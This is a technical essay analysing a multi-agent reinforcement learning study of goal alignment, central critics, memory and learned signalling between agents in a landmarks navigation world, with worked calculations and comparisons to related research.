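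One possible explanation is that the tests include fewer individual goals than an even draw would. If one test in six used an individual goal, a perfect pair would average 11/12, which is very close to the score of 0.9166. Nisioti and colleagues don't mention such a weighting. Their printed list of goals contains one cooperative goal twice, but counting it twice would raise the limit only to 0.864. Masquil and colleagues divided rewards by the highest reward that agents with centrally selected goals could achieve, but a perfect score on that scale would be 1, so this doesn't explain the 0.9166 either.

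The ranking of the three groups should still hold if they all took the same kind of test, but the scale makes it harder to turn the scores into success rates. One can estimate those rates by assuming that 0.9166 is the highest possible score, which would also explain why it has no margin of error, and that independent agents achieve all their individual goals. Independent agents would then achieve about 89% of cooperative goals if one test in six uses an individual goal, or about 88% if the goals are drawn evenly and the rewards have only been rescaled.

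So independent agents probably fail about one cooperative test in nine. This weakness is real but smaller than some descriptions of the study suggest. In the landmarks world, two agents pursuing different goals can sometimes coordinate because some different goals are compatible, and even independent agents learn to achieve most cooperative goals. Inria's *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a summary of the project that funded the work, states instead that "two agents pursuing different goals cannot coordinate".

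### Fewer landmarks and fewer kinds of goals

With three landmarks, training takes about a tenth as long and the groups differ less in the tests. Nisioti and colleagues call the differences "more pronounced" in the smaller world in their main text but report the opposite in their appendix, and Hamon changes the sentence to "less pronounced". Nisioti and colleagues also write that independent agents match the performance of central goal selection in this world.

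One would expect this if clashing goals are the problem, since separately drawn goals are compatible far more often with three landmarks. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that alignment matters more as the environment becomes more complex. Their evidence comes from two versions of the same room that differ mainly in the number of goals. Obstacles or tasks with several steps would add a different kind of complexity, and alignment might matter more or less there.

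Independent agents do collect the least reward during training in the small world, but this is a poor guide to their skill. Even perfectly skilled agents would lose rewards to clashing goals. Using the limits from the previous section and an even draw of goals, the highest average reward per agent in training is:

| | Independent agents | Central goal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 0.58 | 0.75 |
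| Six landmarks | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The tests are more informative than the training reward because an independent pair could have a low training reward and still do very well when given matching goals.

When Nisioti and colleagues also removed the individual goals from both training and testing, the gaps between the groups widened in both worlds. They report these runs only as curves, without final scores, so it is hard to say how much the gaps widened.

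Leaving individual goals out of the average would widen the gap somewhat even if the agents were as good at cooperative goals as before. Lowering alignment has little effect on individual goals, so including them makes the gap smaller. If they make up one test in six, removing them would widen the six-landmark gap from 0.089 to about 0.107.

The agents may also learn less well without individual goals. An agent whose goal is a single landmark gets a reward for reaching it whatever its partner does, and it needs the same driving skill for cooperative goals. Its partner can also get some practice at a cooperative goal that includes the same landmark. Without individual goals, the share of episodes in which a partner's goal fits completely falls from 14% to 7% with six landmarks and from 50% to 33% with three.

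Independent agents that draw only from the 15 cooperative goals pick the same one in 6.7% of episodes, up from 3.4% when individual goals were included. With three landmarks, alignment rises from 8.3% to 33%. Independent agents fall further behind even though they are aligned more often. Goal alignment is useful for comparing groups with the same list of goals, but it doesn't measure the help that agents get from goals that are different but compatible.

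### Who goes where

Two agents with the same cooperative goal can still fail if both go to the same landmark. Nisioti and colleagues therefore note that alignment is not sufficient for acting optimally, although in their abstract they call it a sufficient condition for mastering all the goals. The two statements are compatible if the one in the abstract is about what happened in these experiments. Agents that always shared a goal did learn to divide the landmarks between them, but sharing a goal did not guarantee this.

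Nisioti and colleagues expected the agents to specialise, because adapting to a partner is hard without a memory and without observing which way the partner is moving. To measure specialisation, they give an agent the same cooperative goal many times and calculate the share of episodes in which it goes to the landmark it visits more. If an agent with the goal 101000 goes to landmark 1 in seven episodes and to landmark 3 in three, its specialisation score for that goal is 0.7. A score of 1 means the agent always goes to the same landmark. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but an agent with no preference would average 0.62 over ten episodes, because one landmark usually gets more visits by chance.

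The last column of the table gives the calculated probability that two agents would go to different landmarks if they had opposite preferences of strength $s$ and chose independently. This probability is $s^2 + (1-s)^2$.

| Imposed alignment | Specialisation score | Chance of choosing different landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 ± 0.0452 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.8066 ± 0.0537 | 69% |
| 100% | 0.92 ± 0.083 | 85% |

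Specialisation rises with alignment, as expected if only episodes with a shared cooperative goal reward it. Scores at 0% and 100% alignment differ clearly, but the margins of neighbouring levels overlap. The plot of these scores is captioned $\beta = 4$, whereas the main experiments use $\beta = 2$, so the scores may come from different runs than the rewards above.

Masquil and colleagues argue that weak specialisation explains why independent agents take longer. This is plausible because two agents that arrive at the same landmark have to resolve the conflict, and 500 steps often give them time to do so. Episodes would then get longer, but few would fail as a result. However, because the experiment imposed alignment rather than specialisation, it shows that alignment increases both specialisation and performance, but not how much of the improvement in performance comes from specialisation.

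Specialisation probably explains only part of the 100% group's success. If 0.9166 is a perfect score, this group succeeds in essentially every test, while fixed habits of the measured strength would send the agents to different landmarks only about 85% of the time. The remaining successes would have to come from the agents reacting to what they see. They start at random positions and can see each other, so an agent might leave its usual landmark to a partner that is much closer, or move on when it finds the landmark taken. Agents trained with a central critic also specialise less than the 100% group, yet do slightly better than independent agents.

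A division of labour that one pair learns may also fail when its agents get new partners. In one run, the first agent might learn to take landmark 1 and the second landmark 4, while in another run they might learn the reverse. The first agent from one run and the second agent from the other would then tend to go to the same landmark if they were paired. If each chose its preferred landmark 92% of the time without reacting to the other, they would choose different landmarks only 15% of the time. Nisioti and colleagues always test agents with the partners they trained with, so the scores do not measure how well an agent would cooperate with a new partner.

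The same problem could arise in larger groups, where an agent may have a different partner in each episode and the right landmark depends on the partner. Nisioti and colleagues tested only pairs, and they expect specialisation to stop being the best strategy with more agents. They suggest that these agents would need a memory to track what the others are doing, and policies that take the messages as input.

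## Experiments that give agents more information but leave their goals unaligned

Independent agents score 0.83 in the six-landmark tests, compared with 0.92 for agents that always share a goal. They may score lower because they can't tell an episode that couldn't succeed from one they played badly. If so, better information should help them even if they still draw their goals separately. Nisioti and colleagues tested this by changing what the agents' networks receive. They report the results for these designs as curves without final scores, so the table gives only a ranking.

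| Design | What the policy receives | What the critic receives | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Own observation and goal | Own observation and goal | Baseline |
| Both goals visible | Own observation, both goals | Own observation, both goals | No better |
| Central critic | Own observation and goal | Both agents' observations, actions and goals | Slightly better |
| Critic with both goals | Own observation and goal | Own observation and action, both goals | Same as central critic |
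| Memory | Own observation and goal, plus a memory of earlier steps | Own agent's information | Worst |

### Showing each agent its partner's goal

The simplest change is to add the partner's goal to each agent's observations. An agent whose goal is landmarks 1 and 2 can then observe when its partner's goal is landmarks 3 and 4.

This could remove noise because a critic that receives both goals can predict a reward of 0 in an episode that cannot succeed. The reward then matches the prediction, so the policy changes little. A critic that receives only its own agent's goal predicts a higher reward, so in the same episode the reward falls below the prediction whatever the agent did.

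The critics did learn to recognise hopeless episodes. Nisioti and colleagues examined their predictions for pairs of cooperative goals in five training runs and found that they were very low when the goals had no landmark in common. When the goals shared one landmark, some predictions were low and others high, and the high ones reflected the partner's habits. In one run, agent 1's critic predicted high rewards for the goals 110000, 101000, 100100 and 100001 whenever agent 0 had the goal 101000. All four include landmark 1, where agent 0 apparently tended to go, so agent 1 only had to cover the other landmark. The goal 100010 should have been just as easy, but Nisioti and colleagues don't list it. Perhaps agent 1 hadn't trained enough on that pair.

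Despite the extra information, the agents did no better in the tests than independent agents. The earlier rough calculation suggested that recognising hopeless episodes would cut the practice an agent needs to about a quarter, but no such reduction occurred. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that independent agents fail because so many of their episodes are infeasible. They also cite the three-landmark world, where independent agents catch up, but having fewer landmarks reduces noise as well as scarcity.

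Giving each policy the partner's goal reduces the noise but also makes the policy's task harder, which might have cancelled out a real benefit from the reduced noise. The partner's goal adds only six numbers to the input, but it turns 21 goals into 441 pairs of goals. Both agents have the same goal during evaluation, and each of these matching pairs comes up in only one training episode out of 441. What an independent agent learned about landmarks 1 and 2 carries over to evaluation, because its policy's input does not include the partner's goal. A policy that receives both goals has to generalise from other pairs.

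The tests also leave out the situations where the extra information should help most. An agent that knows its partner's goal could exploit overlaps between different goals, like the one above, but these never come up in the tests because both agents have the same goal.

### Giving the partner's goal only to the critic

A central critic avoids the first problem because the critic receives the partner's goal but the policy doesn't. Agents with a central critic did slightly better than independent agents but worse than agents with aligned goals.

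Videos of the tests also showed these agents adapting to each other during the episode, which fits their weaker specialisation. Nisioti and colleagues suggest this adaptation may explain the better results.

Nisioti and colleagues trained another version to find out why the central critic did better than making both goals visible. Its critic received both goals but only its own agent's observation and action. This version did as well as the full central critic, so the critic gained nothing measurable from the partner's observations and actions. It differed from the agents with both goals visible only in that its policy did not receive the partner's goal. Giving the policy that goal had therefore held those agents back. The researchers think policies that receive both goals may need more tuning because their input is larger, or may simply be harder to learn.

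This version is also the cleanest available test of the effect of noise, because it differs from independent agents only in that the critic knows the partner's goal. That knowledge produced a small gain and left most of the problem unsolved, so noise seems to do some harm, but less than the shortage of useful practice.

Some noise remains even here, because the right landmark for an agent can depend on a goal that its policy can't observe. The experiment shows that the noise a better critic can remove matters little, but the remaining noise may matter more.

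### Why a better-informed critic helps so little

There is a theoretical reason to expect only a small gain. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that central and independent critics push a policy in the same direction on average, provided both have learned to predict accurately from the agents' histories. The two kinds of prediction are related by

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right].$$

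Here $Q$ is the central critic's prediction, given the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all agents, and $Q_i$ is the independent critic's prediction, given only agent $i$'s history $h_i$ and action $a_i$. Suppose a move has an expected reward of 0.9 for one seventh of the partner's possible goals and 0 for the rest. A central critic predicts 0.9 or 0 depending on the partner's goal, while an independent critic learns to predict the average, about 0.13. But a policy that doesn't know the partner's goal has to choose the same move for all of them, so its updates average the central critic's predictions over those goals anyway.

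The proof assumes that all agents share one reward, but in the landmarks world they don't. It averages one agent's return at a time, so the argument should still hold when each agent has a critic for its own reward. The argument doesn't cover agents whose policies receive both goals, because those agents can choose different moves for different partners.

The same work proves that a central critic makes individual updates at least as variable as an independent critic does. The proof assumes critics that are already accurate, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gain that Nisioti and colleagues found. In practice, an independent critic must learn its averages from rewards that depend on a goal it can't observe, while a central critic can learn each case separately. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice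 as a trade-off between less biased predictions from a central critic and less variable updates from an independent one, so neither is expected to perform better every time.

The PPO settings probably also reduce the effect of hopeless episodes. PPO calculates the credit for a move partly from the rewards that follow and partly from the critic's predictions over the next few steps. Nisioti and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 and a second factor, $\lambda$, of 0.9, so the direct weight of a later reward shrinks by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$ per step. A reward 50 steps away has a direct weight of 0.3%. Success or failure at the end of a long episode therefore affects the credit for early moves almost entirely through the critic's predictions. When an independent agent with the goal 110000 approaches landmark 1, its critic may predict more reward than it did a moment earlier,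 and the move then gets credit even if the partner's goal makes success impossible.

Two further experiments could separate the effects of noise and scarcity more directly. The first would train independent agents but delete every infeasible episode before updating the networks, which would remove the noise without enlarging the policy's input. The second would train independent agents 21 times as long, until they had pursued each goal together as often as agents under central goal selection. If they then performed as well as those agents, scarcity would explain nearly all of the gap.

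### Memory

An agent with a memory might also work out its partner's goal by watching where the partner goes, so Nisioti and colleagues trained agents with recurrent policies, which carry information from step to step.

Agents with memory whose goals were drawn separately collected as little reward in training as independent agents without memory, and they did worst of all in the tests. They reached the maximum reward when they had the same goals, so memory itself doesn't prevent them from learning the task.

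Nisioti and colleagues suspect that recurrent policies are more sensitive to noise. This result is the strongest evidence that noise is a cause of failure, but it is hard to interpret. Sharing goals removes the scarcity of useful episodes as well as the noise, and a recurrent policy has more to learn, so it may just need more of those episodes. Nisioti and colleagues also used the same settings for all methods and acknowledge that a larger network might have helped.

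Memory often helps little, even when agents have no conflicting goals. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without memory in 37 scenarios where each team shares one reward. Only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high returns. In the rest, an agent's current observation was usually enough.

Memory did help in all three small particle worlds they studied in detail. In one, Simple Spread, a team has to cover landmarks, much as in the landmarks world. In another, Simple Reference, two agents see each other's goals and can exchange messages. These benefits suggest that the poor result of Nisioti and colleagues has more to do with mismatched goals, or with tuning, than with landmark tasks being unsuited to memory.

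### Choosing goals by learning progress

Nisioti and colleagues also tried changing how the agents choose their goals, without letting them communicate. Each agent measured its learning progress, meaning the recent change in how well it did at each goal, and practised most where that change was largest. They hoped both agents would begin with the easier individual goals and move on to cooperative ones at about the same time, which might have raised alignment without any coordination.

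For each goal $i$, an agent keeps its average reward $C_i$ over the last $w$ episodes in which it had that goal. After $n$ such episodes, its learning progress is

$$LP_i[n] = C_i[n] - C_i[n-w].$$

It then chooses its next goal out of $K$ goals with probabilities

$$p(g_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{K} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}|LP_j|},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of choices that it makes at random. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so an agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting.

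The original method for single agents measures progress in separate test rounds. Nisioti and colleagues wanted to keep goal selection decentralised, so they used only the rewards from training. The resulting estimates of progress were very noisy. Agents chose their goals more or less at random and didn't move from individual to cooperative goals, and performance didn't improve. The progress curves for individual goals looked like those of an agent learning alone, but the curves for cooperative goals never settled.

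A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent's success rate at a cooperative goal rises evenly from 0 to 1/3, the limit for separately drawn goals with six landmarks, over 2,000 episodes with that goal. If $w$ is 100, the true progress from one window to the next is 0.017. (The 2,000 and the 100 are invented.) But the agent compares two averages of 100 successes and failures each, so chance alone gives its estimate a standard deviation of

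$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{w}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate. This is 0.053 halfway through and 0.067 at the end, or three to four times the true progress.

The fluctuation continues even after the agent has stopped improving, because success still depends on which goal its partner draws. Success on an individual goal that the agent always achieves does not fluctuate. The agent would therefore keep returning to cooperative goals because it mistakes luck for learning. Its partner would do the same, but not necessarily for the same goals at the same time.

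A longer window would reduce the noise. With $w = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation halfway through would be about 0.02, well below the true progress of 0.17. But the agent would need 2,000 episodes with a goal before it could compare two full windows, and by then it would have finished learning that goal.

### The wider dispute over independent learning

Independent learning is attractive because each agent can ignore joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. But as each agent improves, it changes the world in which the others are learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that performance suffers when agents don't take this into account.

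*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares independent learners with joint-action learners. Independent learners estimate the value of their own actions and ignore the other agents. Joint-action learners see what the others did after each round, estimate the value of every combination of actions, and track how often the others choose each action. Nisioti and colleagues liken their independent agents to independent learners and their agents that see both goals to joint-action learners.

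In the simplest game, two agents choose between two options and get 10 if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. Over 100 trials, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners. Claus and Boutilier attribute this to the way joint-action learners choose, which is to average the value of each combination over their partner's past behaviour. If the partner has taken the first option 60% of the time, a joint-action learner knows that matching gives 10, so it values the first option at $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and the second at 4. An independent learner's running averages approach roughly the same two numbers, so knowing the value of each combination makes little difference.

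This reasoning applies better to the central critic than to agents that can see both goals. Those agents know their partner's goal before they act, so they don't need to average over it.

Claus and Boutilier also found a way to make the extra information useful. In another game, two agents could get 10 by coordinating on either of two options or get 2 with a safe one, but they were penalized if they each chose a different one of the two better options. Joint-action learners reached 10 less often as the penalty grew. When they used a more optimistic rule, they reached 10 every time with a penalty of 10. Each agent rated an option by its best possible outcome, multiplied by the estimated chance that its partner would choose the option needed to get it. Independent learners can't use this rule because they don't know the value of each combination of options.

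Central critics run into a similar obstacle in the climbing game, which also comes from Claus and Boutilier. Both agents get the reward shown:

| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Agent 1 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1 gets an average reward of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Agent 1 therefore learns to choose C more often, and so does agent 2. A central critic can learn that the agents get 11 when both choose A, but each policy is still updated according to the averages. In the experiments of *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agents ended up choosing C and getting 5, whether they had a central critic or separate ones. A single controller that chose both actions always found the pair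 that gives 11.

Recent comparisons of independent PPO with multi-agent PPO, which has a central critic, have had mixed results. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), multi-agent PPO learned a board game faster than independent learners and earned more in the long run. In *TABX* (2026), which introduces a battle simulator, both did well in most scenarios, but independent PPO did better in three of them. *TABX* relates this to 2020 work by de Witt and colleagues, citing it as evidence that central critics can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates.

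Most such comparisons can't show how far either method falls short of the best possible result. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used systems small enough that they could calculate a nearly optimal solution. Each of four agents inspects and repairs one component, and the system works as long as enough components do. All agents share the same costs. The table shows how much more the best of ten training runs cost than the nearly optimal solution, calculated from their results.

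| Components that must work | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO | Separate choices with full information | One controller for all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.8% |

When all four components must work, each agent can look after its own, and every method does well. When one is enough, the best plan is to maintain two particular components and let the others fail. The agents then have to work out which of them will do the maintenance, much as two agents with the same cooperative goal have to work out who goes to which landmark. Independent and multi-agent PPO both lose much more in this case, and neither is consistently better.

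The column for separate choices with full information is the most relevant to agents that can see both goals. Each policy in it receives all information about the system, during and after training, but still chooses its own action. When one component is required, these policies do only slightly better than multi-agent PPO, while the single controller comes close to the optimum. The methods also use different learning algorithms, so information may not explain every difference in performance. Still, Bhustali and colleagues conclude that access to central information is not enough to solve the coordination problem.

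Their agents always share the same goal. In the landmarks world, by contrast, agents that know everything about each other may still have incompatible goals, and the extra information does not let them choose different ones.

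## Experiments in which agents learn to signal their goals

In Nisioti and colleagues' goal-coordination game, agents can align their goals before an episode starts by using messages that have no meaning at first.

### How the game works

Each agent has its own table with one row per goal and one column per message. With 21 goals and 30 messages, that makes 630 entries, all of which start at 0. An entry is the agent's estimate of the reward it will get when that goal and that message occur together. A round goes as follows:

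1. Chance makes one agent the leader and the other the follower.
2. The leader draws a goal $g$, with all goals equally likely.
3. The leader takes the row for $g$ in its own table and draws a message $m$, favouring messages with high entries.
4. The follower takes the column for $m$ in its own table and draws a goal, favouring goals with high entries.
5. Both agents play the episode. Each policy receives its own agent's goal but not the message.
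6. Each agent gets the reward for its own goal, so one may succeed while the other fails.

The draws use the same formula as Barrett and Zollman's simulations, with $\lambda = 30$. If $C$ is the agent's table, the leader sends message $m$ with probability

$$p(m \mid g) = \frac{e^{30\,C[g,m]}}{\sum_{m'} e^{30\,C[g,m']}}.$$

The follower uses the same formula, except that the sum runs over the goals in the column. After each batch of episodes, an agent takes the average reward $\bar r$ that it got with each pair of goal and message, and updates the entry:

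$$C[g,m] \leftarrow 0.9\,C[g,m] + 0.1\,\bar r.$$

The agents update their policies on the same batch, so they learn to signal and to move around the room at the same time.

Neither agent sees the other's table. (In the printed pseudocode, the follower draws its goal from the leader's table, but in the text and the diagram it uses its own.) The two agents choose their goals themselves, though something still has to decide which of them leads.

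Because each agent uses a single table for both sending and reading, what it learns about a message by sending it also affects how it reads that message. This is useful because, with separate tables, the pair could end up with a different code for each direction.

### From names to goals

Nisioti and colleagues adapted the idea from the Naming Game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels devised in the 1990s to study how a group can build a shared vocabulary without anyone designing it. In *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, Steels (1996) shows a run in which 10 agents have five possible words for one meaning. Agents are more likely to change a word the less success they have had with it. The words compete for a while, and then all the agents use the same one.

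A later version, which Steels (2015) describes in *The Talking Heads experiment*, keeps a table of scores. The game picks a speaker and a hearer at random from a population. The speaker chooses a meaning and sends the word with the highest score for it, or invents a word if it has none. The hearer replies with the meaning it associates most strongly with the word. If this meaning is right, both agents raise the score of the word-meaning pair they used by 0.1 and lower the scores of its rivals by 0.1. If it is wrong, they lower the scores of the pairs they used, and the speaker reveals the meaning it chose.

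Five agents with five meanings reached complete agreement within 250 games. Twenty agents with 20 meanings understood each other more than 95% of the time after about 5,000 games. By then, each agent had encountered each meaning only about 10 times.

Other researchers have simplified the game further. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, an agent keeps a list of words for each object and adds any new word it hears. *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (2018) represents each agent's vocabulary as a table of meanings and words in which every entry starts at zero. Nisioti and colleagues use nearly the same table.

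The goal-coordination game differs from the version with scores in several ways:

| | Naming Game | Goal-coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two agents from a population | The same two agents, in random roles |
| Signals | Words that agents invent as needed | A fixed set of messages |
| Choice | The highest score | Random, but strongly favouring high entries |
| Feedback | Whether the hearer was right, and the correct meaning if not | Each agent's own reward |
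| Rivals of a successful pair | Lose score | Stay the same |

The largest difference is in the feedback. Steels calls direct feedback about meaning a scaffold, a simplification that he removes later in the book. Agents in the goal-coordination game never receive such feedback. A follower that fails does not learn which goal the leader had, or whether it failed because it misread the message or because it drove badly. A follower that succeeds may still have misread the message and picked an easy goal.

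### How one lucky episode can start a convention

The published settings make the agents commit quickly. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 on average whenever it uses a particular message for a particular goal, and all other entries in that row stay at 0. After one batch, the entry is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. The exponent in the formula is then $30 \times 0.06 = 1.8$, and the agent sends this message with probability

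$$\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + 29} \approx 17\%.$$

The next batches go the same way:

| Batches in which the agent used the pair | Entry | Chance of sending this message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.114 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.163 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.206 | 94% |

The message becomes the agent's usual choice long before the entry gets anywhere near the true average of 0.6.

Early in training, these averages are also based on very few episodes. If every episode runs to its limit of 500 steps, a batch of 60,000 steps contains 120 episodes. There are 630 pairs of goal and message, so each agent uses a given pair about once every five batches, and the average for a pair is usually the result of a single episode. One lucky success with a cooperative goal raises the pair's entry to 0.1 and the chance of sending that message from 3% to 41%.

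Luck of this kind can start a bad convention. Suppose the leader's goal is landmarks 1 and 2, it sends message 7, and the follower happens to choose landmark 1 alone as its goal. The follower drives to landmark 1 and the leader to landmark 2. Both succeed, and the leader receives a reward of 1 and the follower 1/2. The leader is now much more likely to send message 7 for this goal, and the follower's chance of answering with landmark 1 rises from 5% to 18%. If they keep succeeding this way for ten batches, the follower's entry reaches 0.33. It then tries each other goal only about once in 17,500 times, including the goal of both landmarks, which would double its reward.

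Switching roles can correct a poor reading of a message. When the follower becomes the leader and its own goal is landmarks 1 and 2, it may try message 7. Its partner already connects that message with both landmarks and will probably choose them. If the pair succeeds, the new leader's entry for both landmarks and message 7 begins to rise towards 1, while its old entry for landmark 1 can't exceed 1/2. The first entry overtakes the second after about seven rewarded batches. But this works only if the agent hasn't already settled on another message for that goal.

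Chance successes that don't recur are less of a danger. Each batch in which the agents use a pair and fail lowers that pair's entry by a tenth, so a message that worked once by chance loses its lead after a few dozen failures at most. The published rule is undefined for a pair that an agent did not use in a batch, because it would divide zero by zero. The figures above assume that such entries stay unchanged. If they also shrank by a tenth, early chance successes would fade faster, but so would correct conventions for rare goals.

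### What the agents achieved

At the end of training, the pairs that had played the goal-coordination game scored 0.9144 ± 0.0044 in the six-landmark tests. This closed about 98% of the gap between independent agents and agents with centrally selected goals, without anyone imposing a shared goal on the pairs.

By this measure, however, the game is no better than imposing the same goal in half of the episodes, which closed 96% of the gap. By the end of training, though, pairs that had learned to signal completed their goals as quickly as pairs under central goal selection, while the 50% group was still slower.

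The agents do not use their messages in these tests, because the experimenters give both agents the same goal. The score therefore measures the skills that the agents learned with the help of signalling, and only indirectly how well they signal. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, suggest measuring signalling more directly by blocking communication and seeing how much reward a team loses. In the six-landmark world, a skilled pair with scrambled messages would have to choose goals separately, and its average reward in training could not exceed the 0.38 calculated earlier for independent agents. With a perfect code for sharing goals, the pair's average reward could reach 0.86.

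After 6.6 million steps, the pairs were still collecting less reward and taking longer to complete their goals than pairs under central goal selection. They started slowly because the leader's message and the follower's choice of goal are random while all entries are 0, which makes the agents' training identical to that of independent agents. Cope and McBurney describe the general difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, since sending a message can't bring a reward until the listener knows how to use it. Designers often avoid this problem by training the agents centrally, so that the listener's errors directly correct the sender's network. Nisioti and colleagues don't train their agents centrally, so the agents have to wait for episodes in which the follower picks a suitable goal by chance and both agents achieve it.

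Once the agents begin to succeed, their tables change within a few batches. Nisioti and colleagues looked at one pair's tables at three points in training. Early on, most entries were low and the two agents' tables did not match. By the middle of training, the tables were almost identical.

Nisioti and colleagues also tracked a random selection of goals one by one. Alignment and reward rose together for cooperative goals, while the reward for individual goals reached its maximum whether or not the agents shared the goal. The researchers interpret the joint rise as improvements in one driving improvements in the other. This is plausible because learning to align goals and learning to achieve them depend on each other, but the curves for cooperative goals alone can't establish it, since two quantities that both improve with training will rise together anyway. The contrast with individual goals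 is better evidence, because the same agents learned those goals over the same period without needing to align.

A designer could also program a signaling code in advance instead of having the agents learn one. The leader would then transmit its goal and the follower would adopt it, which amounts to central goal selection with the leader as the selector. Comparing the learned code with central goal selection therefore also compares it with a perfect handwritten code. In the tests, the learned code performs as well as central goal selection but no better. Similarly, *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) found that research on learned communication between agents had not yet definitively shown that any task benefits from it.

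Nisioti and colleagues argue for learning the code because it would let robots from different manufacturers cooperate even if they represent their goals differently. They did not test this, but for simple differences it follows from how the tables work. The rows are only labels, so shuffling one agent's rows would not affect what the pair can learn. It is less clear what would happen if one robot's goals had no exact counterparts among the other's.

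### Why 21 messages are too few

In principle, 21 messages are enough for 21 goals. Nisioti and colleagues compared pairs with 21, 30 and 40 messages. All eventually did about equally well in the tests, but pairs with 21 messages took longer. During training, these pairs never reached perfect alignment and collected slightly less reward. Going from 30 to 40 messages brought no further benefit.

The tables showed a deadlock. For example, the leader might use message 5 for the goal of landmarks 1 and 2, while the follower reads it as landmarks 1 and 3. If the other 19 goals have a message each, only one message remains. The agents could keep message 5 for one of the two goals and use the remaining message for the other, unless they already disagree about that message in the opposite way, with the leader using it for landmarks 1 and 3 and the follower reading it as landmarks 1 and 2. Neither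 agent can then fix the code alone, and all the other messages are taken. Nisioti and colleagues found that one early error of this kind left at least two goals misaligned until the end of training.

With 30 messages, nine are left over. The leader can try one of these for landmarks 1 and 2 without disturbing any existing convention, and the follower, whose entries in that column are all near 0, might respond with the right goal. To estimate roughly how often this happens, suppose the leader earns 0.2 on average with message 5, because the two goals overlap and the message sometimes succeeds. The leader then tries one of the nine spare messages in about 2% of the episodes with this goal, and the follower picks the right goal in 1 out of 21 of those. The agents therefore get a chance to make the repair about once in 1,000 such episodes. That is slow, but an agent leads with each goal at least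 2,000 times if training lasts 42.6 million steps.

The same calculation shows which errors spare messages can't repair. If a misread message still earns the leader its full reward, as when the follower reads "landmarks 1 and 2" as "landmark 1", that message's entry approaches 1 and the leader almost never tries another. As in the signalling games described earlier, spare messages make a flawed code less likely but don't rule it out, and the flaws that remain are mostly ones that don't reduce the leader's reward.

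### When the follower has a better idea

Nisioti and colleagues then varied $\beta$ in the three-landmark world, with values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. As calculated earlier, a cooperative goal is worth choosing only if its chance of success is higher than $1/\beta$, the safe reward for an individual goal:

| $\beta$ | Reward for an individual goal | Chance of success above which a cooperative goal pays more |
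|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 12.5% |

Pairs with low values of $\beta$ took longer to reach the best performance. Nisioti and colleagues explain that the followers had too little incentive to choose cooperative goals when individual goals earned rewards regardless of what the leader was doing.

One reason pairs with $\beta = 1$ learned to cooperate at all could be that the leader has some control over the follower through its choice of message. If the follower only ever chooses single landmarks, a leader whose goal is landmarks 1 and 2 can still learn to send the message that the follower reads as "landmark 1", and then drive to landmark 2. The leader thus practices its cooperative goal, and both agents get this practice because they swap roles.

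Alignment fell at high values of $\beta$. When the leader had an individual goal, followers learned to choose a cooperative goal that included the leader's landmark. Nisioti and colleagues call this the "risky follower". In one pair of agents with three landmarks and $\beta = 4$, the leader had landmark 3 as its goal and sent message 0, which the follower interpreted as landmarks 1 and 3. The leader went to landmark 3 to achieve its own goal, so the follower only had to cover landmark 1. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate will buy pasta tonight. You might then buy sauce to go with it instead of rice for yourself.

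The choice is risky because the follower gets nothing if it has misread the message or the leader fails, whereas it could have reached a landmark alone. The risk is small once the agents are skilled. The leader has only one landmark to go to, so the agents don't have to work out who goes where. If a stopped agent still counts as occupying its landmark, the follower can also take its time.

The effect shows up in the rewards. With three landmarks, half of the goals are individual and half are cooperative. Under central goal selection with $\beta = 4$, an agent that always succeeds therefore earns an average of

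$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.625,$$

and a pair earns 1.25. Pairs that had learned to signal earned more than this in training. Their leaders still draw goals evenly and can't average more than 0.625, but a follower that always finds a suitable cooperative goal can earn 1 every time. The limit for the pair is then 1.625, or 0.8125 per agent. In the six-landmark world, fewer goals are individual, so there is less to gain. With the same $\beta$, the limit per agent rises only from 0.79 to 0.89.

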